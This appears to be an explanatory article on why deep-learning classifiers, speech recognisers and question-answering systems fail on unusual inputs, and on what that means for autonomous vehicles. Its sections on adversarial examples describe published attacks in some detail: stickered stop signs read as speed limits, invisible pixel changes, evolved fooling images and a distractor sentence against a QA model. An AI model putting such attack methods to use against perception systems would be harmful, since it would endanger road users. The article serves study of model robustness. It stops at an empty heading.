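# Brittle Failures of Deep Learning in Vision, Speech and Question Answering, and What They Mean for Autonomous Vehicles

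## What these failures are and how the systems work

Deep learning trains a computer to do a task from examples instead of written rules. To make a program that can tell a stop sign from a speed limit sign, engineers show many correctly labeled pictures to a neural network, which is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. A training procedure changes the numbers until the outputs mostly agree with the labels. Deep learning became the dominant method in image recognition after 2012, and soon afterward in speech recognition and language processing. Automated vehicles rely on it to identify what is around them. It does very well on standard tests, but it also produces brittle failures, which are gross errors on inputs that differ from familiar ones in ways people barely notice or easily handle.

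A road-sign classifier classified a stop sign with a few black and white stickers on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, 2017). Another network labelled an overturned school bus on a snowy road a snowplow, as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus recounts in the Nautilus essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022). A question answering system correctly named John Elway as a Super Bowl quarterback, but switched to "Jeff Dean" after Jia and Liang added one irrelevant sentence to the passage (*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, 2017).

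The crash in the stop-sign case is hypothetical, though people often retell it as though a car had driven through a junction. Eykholt's team had built the classifiers themselves, and Fortune's *Researchers Show How Simple Stickers Could Trick Self-Driving Cars* (2017) quoted their caveat that the attack "would most likely not work as-is on existing self-driving cars." Retellings tend to omit this caveat. In a 2019 interview, Flagship Pioneering's *Brittle, Greedy, Opaque, and Shallow*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks attributed the misreading to the algorithms that self-driving cars use. Most later sign attacks had the same limit, since very few researchers had tried theirs on commercial vehicles, according to *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024).

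### From pixels to a label

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue. An image classifier passes these numbers through a stack of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, applies a simple operation to the results and passes them on. Units in the early layers may respond to something like a horizontal line, and units in later layers to more complicated parts of a picture. A layer near the end produces the feature vector, a list of perhaps two thousand numbers that represents the picture from then on. The last layer turns that list into one score for each class the network was built to recognise.

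A final step converts the scores into shares of probability. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. With three classes and scores of 5 for "bus", 2 for "truck" and 1 for "plow", the shares are about 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The largest share is the network's confidence in its answer. *Do You See What I See?* (2022), a guide to automated content analysis, suggests thinking of the output as a guess, which is sensible because confidence need not equal the chance of being right. The shares must also add up to 100% across a fixed list of categories. ResNet-50, a popular classifier with fifty layers, has 1,000 object categories in its standard form and no category for "something else", so it divides all its confidence among those 1,000 whatever the picture shows.

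Training sets the weights. The procedure feeds in a labelled picture, measures how far the output is from the label, calculates which way a small change to each weight would reduce the error, and makes those changes. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The network that started the boom in 2012 learned 60 million weights from roughly a million pictures, as Marcus (2018) recounts in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*. The procedure keeps whatever combinations of features separated buses from the other categories in those pictures, and it doesn't include a definition of a bus.

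Engineers do build in one useful fact about objects, which is that they stay the same when they move across an image. Most vision networks of that period apply the same small feature detectors at every position, a technique called convolution, so they detect a circle at the top left the same way as one at the bottom right. The networks still have to learn from examples how an object looks when it is turned over or seen from behind.

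A classifier gives one answer for a whole picture, which has usually been cropped to the object beforehand. A car's camera captures an entire street, which calls for object detection, the harder task of finding every object of interest, drawing a box around each and labelling the boxes. A detector can fail in ways a classifier cannot, such as missing a pedestrian altogether or drawing a box where there is nothing. Results for one do not automatically carry over to the other. Eykholt and colleagues note that another group's altered signs failed to fool the detectors of the time, though Eykholt's group had since extended its own method to a detector.

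### From sound to words, and from words to more words

Speech recognition also starts with numbers. A microphone signal is a series of measurements, as many as 70,000 in five seconds of audio, according to *Hidden Messages Fool AI* in Communications of the ACM. A typical recogniser cuts the series into slices of a few hundredths of a second and measures how much energy each slice has at each pitch. A network then assigns probabilities to the speech sounds or letters each slice might belong to. Finally, the system searches for the sequence of words that best fits all the slices, usually taking into account which words tend to follow which. This helps it recognise mumbled speech, but can also lead it to replace an unusual phrase with a common one.

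A language model processes only text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every word or piece of a word that might come next, picks one, appends it, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. Training consists largely of making these predictions on existing documents and correcting the weights when they are wrong. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis tested GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, with a story in which you pour some cranberry juice, absent-mindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice, cannot smell it because of a cold, and are very thirsty. GPT-3's continuation was that you drink it and die. Stories in which somebody cannot smell a drink probably tend to end that way, which may be why GPT-3 produced this ending even though grape juice is harmless. GPT-3 is now an old model, and its mistakes are weak evidence of what a current one would write.

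The question-answering system that wrongly answered "Jeff Dean" could only select a span of text from the passage it was given. It assigned probabilities to the possible spans, so in that respect it was closer to a classifier than to a chatbot.

### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

Each of these systems learned from a range of examples. The training distribution is that range, including how often each kind of example appears. An out-of-distribution input is unlike those examples. A picture of an overturned bus may be out-of-distribution even for a network trained on a thousand pictures of buses, since nearly all of those buses will have been upright.

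An experiment Marcus ran in 1997 shows the difference clearly. He trained small networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers. The networks copied the even numbers they had been trained on and some new ones, but given 15, they returned 14. In binary, 15 is 1111 and 14 is 1110. Even numbers always end in 0 in binary, so the networks had never had an example in which the last output should be 1, and they left it at 0. A person would say the rule was "copy it", but the training examples fitted "copy it, and end in 0" equally well. These networks were tiny by modern standards. Training them on more even numbers would not have fixed the problem, though including odd numbers would have.

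An adversarial input, such as the sticker-covered stop sign, is one that somebody has altered or constructed on purpose to make a system err. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) insist that this purpose makes an input adversarial, and that the input itself need not be special. Research on such inputs grew quickly after 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues at Google got a classifier to call a photograph of a school bus an ostrich by changing many pixels by amounts too small to see. A natural failure is an error on an ordinary input that nobody designed to deceive, such as a photograph of a real accident.

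The distinction between adversarial and natural failures is not always clear. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) used a computer to search for positions of familiar objects that a classifier gets wrong, as an attacker would, and then found real photographs of objects in similar positions. For this reason, the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) places their study on the boundary between the two research fields. The distinction still matters for road safety because natural failures will occur without an attacker if cars drive enough miles, while the frequency of adversarial failures depends on whether people have a motive and some access to attack.

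### Why a high test score can hide gross errors

Developers normally test a network on examples held back from the collection used to train it, and report its average accuracy. Suppose a test has 10,000 street pictures, one of which shows a vehicle on its side. A network that fails on every overturned vehicle but makes no other mistakes scores 99.99%. It would get the same score if its only error were confusing two models of van.

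Held-out examples also have the same gaps as the collection they came from. Alcorn and colleagues note that the standard image sets consist of photographs that people chose to take, and people mostly photograph things the right way up. Inception-v3, the Google classifier they studied, labels 77.45% of ImageNet test pictures correctly. When they placed 3D models of 30 traffic-related objects in random positions, it labeled the median object correctly 3.09% of the time. Objects on real roads seldom appear in such positions, so this figure does not measure accuracy on roads, but the ImageNet score gives no reason to expect a figure so low.

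A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but doesn't define it. Jia and Liang cite evidence that a program could answer many questions in their test set by finding a phrase of the right type near words from the question. A cue that works in both the training examples and the test raises the score, so the average score doesn't show whether a system relies on it. To find out, someone has to test the system on examples where the cue no longer predicts the right answer.

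### Who catches the error

How much a rare error matters on the road depends on who is supposed to notice it. Driver assistance steers and brakes under human supervision, while a driverless system has no human responsible for watching the road. Product names do not always make this difference clear. Marcus's Nautilus essay describes a Tesla in "Full Self Driving" mode, which was driver assistance despite its name. The car came upon a person standing in the middle of the road with a stop sign. It recognised neither the person, whom the sign partly hid, nor the sign, which was not at the roadside where signs usually are. The human driver, who was responsible for supervising the car, took over.

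Driver assistance relies on a human to take over when the system makes an error, and this does not always work. Alcorn and colleagues mention a Tesla on Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, that failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky and hit it, killing the driver. They say only that the view "might be" out of distribution. A driverless car has no one to take over, so the rest of its system has to compensate for the same error. Evidence about one kind of automation therefore transfers poorly to the other.

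### Matching patterns without understanding

Marcus, Davis and Brooks all attribute these failures to the systems matching patterns without understanding what the patterns are about. Marcus's 2018 appraisal lists ten concerns about deep learning, including its need for large amounts of data, its inability to tell causes from correlations, and answers that "often cannot be fully trusted". One of his better examples is a network that had become very good at Breakout, a video game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, but did badly when researchers changed the height of the paddle. A player with the concept of a paddle would have adjusted within seconds. The researchers worked at a company promoting an alternative method, which is a reason to treat the result with some care. The paper's conclusion is milder than its reputation. Marcus wanted to keep deep learning as one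 tool among several, and thought it excellent for sorting inputs into a limited set of categories when data are plentiful and the test closely resembles the training.

In the 2019 interview with Marcus, Brooks applied the point to vision. People perceive a stop sign as red in very different light because the visual system corrects for the lighting, and he thought networks trained on photographs had developed no equivalent. The same year, Marcus and Davis argued the case at length in their book *Rebooting AI*. In 2022 Marcus doubted that more data and larger networks would cure the problem, and called for hybrids that combine neural networks with explicit rules and symbols. Both Marcus and Brooks had a stake in the argument, because they had by then founded a robotics company on the premise that deep learning was not enough.

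Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of the modern technique, said in 2016 that deep learning would outdo radiologists within five years, and in 2020 that it would be able to do everything. Marcus reported in 2022 that it had not replaced a single radiologist. His own forecasts have also had mixed results. In 2018 he gave "Can you make a salad out of a polyester shirt?" as the sort of question for which deep learning had little to offer, and in 2019 he thought machines were no closer to following a three-way conversation than in 1959. Chatbots now routinely answer such questions and follow such conversations, and language models continued to improve despite the wall he described in his titles.

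People still dispute whether those chatbots understand anything, partly because they have not agreed on what would count as understanding. *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021), which shares much of the critics' diagnosis, argues that calls for machines with common sense don't clearly explain what having it would mean. The critics' narrower prediction is easier to test. Anyone can check it by taking a system that does well on its test set, giving it inputs that differ from its training data, and counting the errors. *Commonsense Reasoning in Computer Vision* (2026) still describes conventional image classifiers as relying on local colour, texture and shape, and as prone to error when an object is partly hidden or in an unfamiliar arrangement.

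## How matching by similarity produces confident errors

Image classifiers nearly all end the same way, whatever their earlier layers look like. By the last layer the network has reduced the picture to a feature vector, and it compares this vector with one learned list of weights per class. The score for class k is

sₖ = wₖ · f + bₖ

Here f is the feature vector, wₖ is the list of weights for the class, and bₖ is a constant called the bias. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, so a class scores high when the picture's large features meet that class's large weights. This is similarity matching, in which a system answers by how closely an input's features resemble learned patterns. Critics call it fuzzy associative matching. The final step, which turns the scores into shares of probability, is called softmax:

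pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

In this formula exp(s) is e to the power of s, and the sum runs over all the classes.

### A bus that scores as a snowplow

An invented network with three features and three classes is enough to show how a confident error arises. Real networks have thousands of features and few of them have names, but suppose these three measure a row of windows above wheels, a slanted slab against snow, and vehicle parts of any kind. The biases are all zero, and training has produced these weights:

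| Class | Windows above wheels | Slab against snow | Vehicle parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 2.25 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Snowplow | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Fire truck | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An upright bus gives the features 2, 0 and 1. Its scores are 6 for bus, 2 for snowplow and 1 for fire truck, and softmax gives bus about 98%. If the bus is lying on its side in the snow, the windows are no longer above the wheels, so the features become 0, 1 and 1. The scores become 1.5, 4 and 1, and snowplow gets about 88%. The arithmetic is correct. A slab against snow was good evidence of a snowplow in the training pictures, and the network stores no fact about buses that would reduce the slab's weight here.

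Softmax depends only on the differences between scores. If we subtract 7.5 from all three, they become −6, −3.5 and −6.5, which are all very poor matches, but snowplow still gets 88%. A class that leads a rival by 2.5 points always gets odds of about 12 to 1 over it, whether it fits the picture well or is only the least bad option.

Confidence also rises with the size of the features. If every feature of the overturned bus doubles, to 0, 2 and 2, the scores double to 3, 8 and 2, and snowplow rises to about 99%. The features are in the same proportions, so the pattern fits snowplow no better, but its lead over bus has grown from 2.5 to 5 points and the odds from 12:1 to about 148:1.

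Nicolas Papernot, then at Google Brain, told Communications of the ACM that softmax is a great tool for training but a poor one for making predictions, since it "does not allow the model to refuse to make a prediction". He and Patrick McDaniel had built a check that compares an input with the training examples at every layer. Adversarial inputs tended to resemble examples from several classes through most of the network, and softmax put one wrong class far ahead only towards the end. The earlier layers therefore often contain signs of a problem that the final percentage doesn't reflect. However, the check also flagged a fair number of correct answers as doubtful.

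### Confidence far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) studies what happens when the doubling in the bus example is repeated without limit. A ReLU is an operation that many networks apply between layers. It replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. A network with ReLUs divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and inside each region every class score is a straight-line function of the input.

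If a picture's pixel values are all multiplied by a number α, and α keeps increasing, the input eventually enters a region that it never leaves, because there are only finitely many regions. Each class score is then α times a slope, plus a constant. The lead of the class with the largest slope grows with α, and its softmax probability approaches 100%. Hein and colleagues proved that this happens for almost any starting picture, provided that no two classes have identical slopes in a region. Identical slopes would be very unlikely in a trained network. Dividing all the scores by a constant afterwards, a common remedy for overconfidence, doesn't prevent the problem.

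They also proved a contrasting result about an older design, the radial basis function network. It scores an input by its distance from stored examples, and each example's contribution shrinks toward zero as the input moves away. Far from all of them, every score is close to zero, so each class gets a nearly equal probability. This matters for the critics' diagnosis because such a network only matches by similarity, yet its confidence falls where it should. The runaway confidence comes from a particular measure of similarity, multiply-and-add, which has no upper limit.

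The theorem does not directly cover photographs, because pixel values have an upper limit, but the experiments do. One network, trained to sort a collection of small photographs called CIFAR-10 into ten categories, averaged 94.9% confidence on test pictures from that collection. It averaged 80.0% on pictures of house numbers, which belonged to none of its categories, and 82.5% on smoothed random noise. The team also scaled up random noise until a network was 99.9% confident, then brought the pixels back into the allowed range. In the four networks tested, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images still got more than 95% confidence.

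Hein and colleagues reduced this overconfidence by training the network on noise and rewarding it for spreading its confidence evenly across categories. The CIFAR-10 network's confidence on house numbers fell to 26.3%, but it stayed at 76.4% on CIFAR-100, a set of similar-looking photographs from other categories. The CIFAR-100 result is more worrying for autonomous vehicles, because an odd street scene looks much more like an ordinary street scene than like noise.

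### Unrecognisable pictures and invisible changes

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for meaningless images that a network would classify with high confidence. Their program started with random images, mutated them, and kept those that raised the network's confidence in some class. With a network trained to read handwritten digits, fewer than 50 rounds produced images that looked nothing like digits but were classified as digits with 99.99% confidence.

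AlexNet, the network that started the boom in 2012, was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 rounds, the median confidence over its 1,000 classes was only 21.59%, though 45 classes had reached 99%. A second version of the program tended to produce regular patterns such as stripes and symmetry, and it raised the median to 88.11%, about the same as for real photographs. People who were told the class could often see which features matched it. The "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "starfish" had orange and the blue of water. Many images repeated one element, and when the researchers deleted some of the copies, confidence usually dropped a little. The repetition had therefore increased AlexNet's confidence, although extra buttons should make a network less confident if it has learned the overall structure of a remote control.

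Christian Szegedy and colleagues had found the opposite case in 2013, the school bus that a network labeled an ostrich after changes nobody could see. The following year, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a common explanation, that small effects add up. A picture 224 pixels square contains about 150,000 numbers. Suppose the score for "ostrich" responds to each number with a weight of about 0.01, positive or negative, and someone moves each number by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the score. Each change adds 0.0001, and together they add 15 points, far more than the 2.5-point lead needed in the bus example. Ordinary camera noise of the same size does far less harm because its effects on the score are random and mostly cancel.

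### Attention as a soft lookup

Language models use softmax too, and not only to choose the next word. Most of them are transformers, a design whose central operation is attention, which lets each word in a passage draw information from the others. The model computes three lists of numbers for every word: a query, a key and a value. It compares one word's query with every word's key, turns the results into shares with softmax, and returns the average of the values weighted by those shares:

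attention = softmax(Q Kᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values. Kᵀ is K with its rows and columns swapped so that the multiplication works. d is the length of a key, and dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing as keys get longer.

Suppose a passage says that a bus slid off a road in the snow and that it was empty. When processing "it", and ignoring the other words for simplicity, the model might score "bus" 4, "road" 2 and "snow" 1. These scores convert to attention shares of about 84%, 11% and 4%, so "it" takes on mostly information about the bus. Unlike an ordinary dictionary, which returns an entry only for an exact match, attention is a soft lookup that returns a blend of all the entries, and the shares must add up to 100% even if none of the entries fits.

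Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, connected this to a much older idea. A Hopfield network, from 1982, is an associative memory: it stores a set of patterns, and when given a damaged or partial one it settles on the stored pattern most like it. Ramsauer and colleagues designed a version that works on continuous numbers, in which one step of recall is

new state = X softmax(β Xᵀ ξ)

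X holds the stored patterns, ξ is the query, and β sets how heavily the best match is weighted over the others. If β is 1/√d and learned matrices produce the patterns and queries, this is the attention formula.

The theory also describes when recall is accurate. A pattern's separation is how much better it matches itself than it matches the most similar other pattern, and recall error falls exponentially as separation rises. The memory returns a well-separated pattern almost exactly after one step. When patterns resemble each other, it returns an average of the group, and when none stands out, it returns something close to the average of all the stored patterns. Brittle failures might arise this way, with an unusual sentence retrieving a blend of common ones, but this is conjecture.

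But the stored patterns in a transformer's attention are the other words in the passage it is processing, not its training examples, so the equivalence doesn't show that the model is looking up remembered text. It also describes a single operation, while a language model stacks many layers of attention with other computations in between, and a long chain of lookups can do things that one lookup cannot. *Modern Hopfield Networks Require Chain-of-Thought to Solve NC^1-Hard Problems* (2024) shows that a fixed number of layers is not enough for the problems in its title, assuming a conjecture that most theorists accept. These problems include working out whether a deeply nested logical formula is true. The limit applies to a model that answers in one pass, but not to one that uses chain-of-thought, which means writing out intermediate steps and feeding them back in.

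### Networks as weighted sums of their training examples

Domingos (2020) makes a stronger claim about training examples in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*. A kernel machine keeps its training examples and answers a new case by adding up their influence, each weighted by its similarity to the case. Domingos argued that deep learning models are mathematically doing approximately the same thing, even though deep learning was supposed to have moved past this by discovering its own representations.

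The argument follows the effect of one training example at a time. Each step of training shifts the weights, and the shift is a sum of contributions, one from every example, in the direction that reduces the error on that example. A shift made for the sake of example xᵢ also moves the output for some other input x. How much it does so depends on whether the two outputs react alike when the weights change. Write ∇y(x) for the list of rates at which the output for x changes with each weight. Then

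dy(x)/dt = −Σᵢ L′ᵢ ∇y(x) · ∇y(xᵢ)

where L′ᵢ is the rate at which the error on example i changes with the network's output for it. Adding up these movements over the whole of training gives

y(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b

K is the accumulated similarity between x and each training example, b is the output of the untrained network, and aᵢ reflects how strongly example i pushed on average. Domingos thought this helped explain brittleness, because kernel machines with many input dimensions are known to perform worse quickly as inputs get further from the nearest training example. Marcus's small networks from 1997, which turned 15 into 14, are consistent with this explanation, since no training example pushed the last digit towards a 1.

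The theorem is weaker than its title suggests. Domingos himself noted that aᵢ and b depend on the input, whereas a true kernel machine gives each example a fixed weight. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, found this dependence hard to interpret. The proof also assumes infinitely small training steps. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, showed that the step sizes used in practice introduce significant error into the formula, and they derived an exact version for classifiers. In their small demonstration with three classes, the exact version gave high confidence in regions far from any training point. The similarity a network learns therefore need not fade with distance, which agrees with what Hein's group proved by a different method.

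A more basic problem is that the theorem is too general. It applies to any smooth model trained by gradient descent, including one that learns exactly the right rule. A network that had learned to copy every binary number correctly would also be a weighted sum of its training examples. Two inputs count as similar here whenever the network's outputs for them respond alike to changes in the weights, even if the inputs look nothing alike. Domingos's example is a sine wave, whose peaks are all similar in this sense however far apart they are. So even if the theorem is correct, it isn't enough to predict whether a given network will fail on an overturned bus.

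Courtois and colleagues tested the limits in practice. The networks completely solved simple problems, and the formula helped explain how. On a harder problem, recovering a shape from its outline, they could not handle samples too different from their training data. The kind of similarity a network learns seems to matter more than the fact that it uses similarity, and experiments on real classifiers can measure that.

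### Texture, small patches and shortcuts

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people and convolutional neural networks (CNNs) rely on the same cues. The study used 1,280 pictures in 16 categories, each combining the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, then a burst of visual noise, and clicked one of 16 icons. Including the accompanying experiments, the study covered 97 people and 48,560 trials.

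Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1% of ResNet-50's. The figures for the other three main networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%. ResNet-50 labelled the elephant-skinned cat an Indian elephant with 63.9% confidence.

The researchers then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that surface texture no longer predicted the class, and trained a new ResNet-50 on the result. The share of its choices that followed shape rose to 81%. It was also more accurate under most kinds of distortion, although it had not been trained on any of them. Both networks had the same design, so the first one's preference for texture had come from its training images, in which texture did predict the class.

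*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) shows that a network can classify most ImageNet pictures from small patches, without using how the patches fit together. Its network, BagNet, looks at a picture only through small square windows. It scores each window separately for every class and averages the scores, so it ignores where the windows lie relative to one another. A picture of five loose wheels can therefore score higher as a bicycle than a photograph of a bicycle. With windows 33 pixels wide, in pictures 224 pixels wide, the right class was among BagNet's top five guesses 87.6% of the time. With 17-pixel windows, the figure was 80.5%, which matches AlexNet.

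Because the scores add up, the researchers could see which windows decided each answer. The network often identified the tench, a large fish, by human fingers against a greenish background, since anglers like to be photographed holding their catch. It recognised book jackets by their lettering and so confused them with printed T-shirts. It classified one picture of a meat cleaver as a Granny Smith apple because of some sliced cucumber.

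BagNet proves that a network can pass the test this way, but not that ordinary networks do. Brendel and Bethge also found some evidence that they do. When they scrambled pictures, preserving local patterns but breaking up the objects, the accuracy of VGG-16, a widely used network of the time, fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. Deeper and more accurate networks made more use of relations between distant parts of the picture.

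Seven years after the first texture result, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) questioned whether "texture" was the right name for the bias in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They pointed out that the "textures" in the cat-and-elephant pictures also carried colour and bits of outline, and filled the background as well as the object. The icons people clicked were silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy was left, using 800 pictures and 20 participants.

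| Cue removed | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture, by smoothing | not quoted here | 80% | not quoted here |
| Overall shape, by shuffling a 3×3 grid | not quoted here | 83% | not quoted here |
| Local shape, by shuffling a 6×6 grid | 76% | 28% | 62% |

Each figure is a share of the model's accuracy on unaltered pictures. The basic ResNet-50 did not need most texture or an object's overall arrangement, but it needed intact pieces somewhere between a sixth and a third of the picture's width. This corrects the claim about texture and is mostly consistent with Brendel and Bethge's point about local evidence. Shuffling also creates false edges where tiles meet, which may explain some of the drop in accuracy.

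Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues argued in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) that many of deep learning's problems are symptoms of one underlying problem, which they called shortcut learning. The fingers around the tench are a typical shortcut, because training doesn't favour the fish over the fingers if both reduce the error. According to *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022), networks tend to learn the easier features if those are enough to classify correctly, and backgrounds are often easier to learn than objects. Animals and students also take shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to tell the colours of a maze's walls apart but were smelling the paint.

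### Other explanations for the same errors

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues at MIT proposed that the networks use real patterns in the data that people miss. Some cues, such as a dog's floppy ear, survive small changes to the pixels, and the researchers called these robust features. Others are faint patterns that correlate with a class but vanish or flip under a tiny change. Ilyas told Communications of the ACM that the result showed "a fundamental misalignment between humans and machine-learning models."

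In the experiment behind this claim, the team altered pictures imperceptibly until a classifier gave the wrong class, such as cat for a picture of a dog. They then relabelled each picture with the wrong class and trained a new network on only these pictures. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled. Yet the new network did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs, so the invisible changes must have carried real information about the new class. This would also explain why Nguyen's group found images that fooled two separately trained networks, since both could have learned the same faint patterns. The account is convincing for inputs like Szegedy's ostrich, but it explains less about the overturned bus, where the change is large and obvious.

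A second explanation is that the training data have gaps and that more data will fill them. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that AlexNet was hardest to fool about cats and dogs, which have far more classes and pictures in ImageNet than other things. Modern training raised ResNet-50's score on the shuffled pictures from 28% to 62% with no change in design, closing about 70% of the gap to people. Burgert and colleagues also found that models trained on both images and text came closest to human behaviour. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023) reports that the share of pictures in the standard test for which the right class was missing from the top five fell from 16.4% in 2012 to under 1%.

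This explanation has done well so far, but some failures return after they are fixed. When Nguyen's team retrained their digit network to recognise fooling images as a separate class, the evolutionary program kept finding new ones over many rounds of retraining. Wichmann and Geirhos, after reviewing the evidence to 2023, called deep networks promising but not yet adequate as models of how people recognise objects. They wanted to know whether networks and people make mistakes on the same pictures, which accuracy alone does not show.

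Marcus, Davis and Brooks favour a third explanation, that the networks lack models of the world. A person who knows that a bus is a rigid body with a front, a roof and an underside can work out roughly how one looks from below without having seen it. Someone who knows what makes a bus tip over also isn't surprised to find one lying in a ditch. A system with neither kind of knowledge needs separate examples for each position and circumstance, and there are too many to collect. Experiments that turn familiar objects into unusual poses bear on this explanation most directly. Brendel and Bethge leaned towards a similar view when they wrote that neither the design of networks nor their training pushes them enough to learn features that reflect causal relations between parts.

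Networks may be able to learn such knowledge without engineers building it in. Wichmann and Geirhos cite work in which networks learned important aspects of everyday physics from visual input alone, and they think deep networks have shown that pictures contain much more information about the three-dimensional world than many vision scientists assumed. If so, the third explanation may be right that older classifiers lacked this knowledge but wrong about how to supply it.

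### Evidence that models also compute in steps

The critics' phrase "fuzzy associative matching" is too simple for language models, at least, because it suggests one comparison followed by an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features associated with Texas became active first and helped produce the answer, Austin. When the researchers swapped in features for California, the model answered Sacramento. A model that had only matched "Dallas" and "capital" to a remembered "Austin" would not have changed its answer this way.

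The same study found that the model combined two methods to add numbers. To add 36 and 59, it used one path to estimate the rough size of the total and another to find the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The second path is a lookup in a learned table, so the computation had steps and at least one of them was a match. Lindsey and colleagues said that their method gave a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They were also studying their own employer's product, and none of their evidence concerns vision or driving. Still, the swap from Texas to California is an intervention, which is better evidence than a correlation.

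### Observations that could separate the explanations

Similarity matching in Domingos's broad sense can't be tested against the other explanations, because every model trained by gradient descent fits it. A narrower version, that errors come from weak matches, can be tested. If it is right, errors should become more frequent as an input's feature vector gets further from those of the nearest training examples, and ordinary-looking inputs close to many examples of the right class should rarely produce errors. Papernot and McDaniel's check measures roughly this. Frequent errors among well-matched inputs would count against the critics.

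Researchers could test the non-robust features explanation by taking a network trained to ignore faint patterns and showing it natural images that other networks misclassify. If it still labels the overturned bus a snowplow, faint patterns did not cause that error. Ignoring faint patterns may not be enough, however. Communications of the ACM reports that Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen and colleagues found that networks trained this way seemed more prone to a different mistake, giving the same answer for completely different images.

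Data gaps and missing world models are harder to tell apart because more data helps in both cases, but how far the improvement spreads can distinguish them. Suppose engineers add thousands of pictures of overturned buses to the training set, and no other overturned vehicles. If the network now recognises overturned buses but still fails on overturned fire trucks, it has only learned another set of patterns, and engineers will have to collect pictures of every other kind of overturned vehicle. If it improves nearly as much on fire trucks, it has learned something general about how turning over changes a vehicle's appearance, without anyone programming it in. Repeating the test on larger and larger models would show whether scale increases this transfer or only the number of separate patterns a network learns.

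## Misread road signs

Road signs ought to suit similarity matching better than almost anything else on a street. They are flat, governments standardise their shapes and colours, and the common kinds are few enough that a network can learn from many examples of each. Gaps in the training data are therefore less likely to explain an error on a stop sign than an error on an overturned bus. Researchers have also tried the same kinds of alteration on signs with both laboratory networks and cars that people can buy, which allows an unusually direct comparison.

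### The stickered stop sign

Eykholt and colleagues built two classifiers for their 2017 experiment. One sorted American signs into 17 types and labelled 91% of its test pictures correctly. The team trained the other on German signs, but replaced the German stop signs with American ones because it had no German stop signs to experiment on. The second classifier labelled 95.7% of its test pictures correctly, and 99.4% of the team's own set of 181 stop-sign pictures.

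A car approaching a junction takes many pictures of the same sign from changing distances and angles, so a pattern that works in only one of them achieves little. Eykholt's team wanted a single physical alteration that would cause the same error throughout the approach and that people would take for ordinary graffiti. They searched for it using full access to both networks' weights. A stranger with stickers would not have that access, though the team argued that an attacker could get a close copy of the weights by reverse-engineering a car.

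The researchers photographed each altered sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to one side. They also filmed some of the signs with a smartphone from a moving car, starting about 250 feet away and driving at up to 20 mph, and ran the classifier on every tenth frame. They counted a trial as a success only if the classifier gave the wrong answer they had chosen in advance and had classified the unaltered sign correctly under the same conditions.

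| Alteration to a stop sign | Classifier | Chosen wrong answer | Success in still photographs | Success in video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size poster resembling a faded stop sign | American | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling written graffiti | American | Speed limit 45 | 66.7% | none reported |
| Black and white stickers | American | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | German | Speed limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |

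The German classifier was much more confident in its errors than the American one. With the black and white stickers, the American classifier gave "speed limit 45" a confidence between 37% and 79%, and "stop" usually came second, at up to 31%. The German classifier gave "speed limit 80" between 95% and 99% when the sign was viewed straight on from 10 feet or more. A car that ignored low-confidence readings might have rejected some of the American classifier's errors, but it would have accepted nearly all of the German one's.

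### The dispute over detectors

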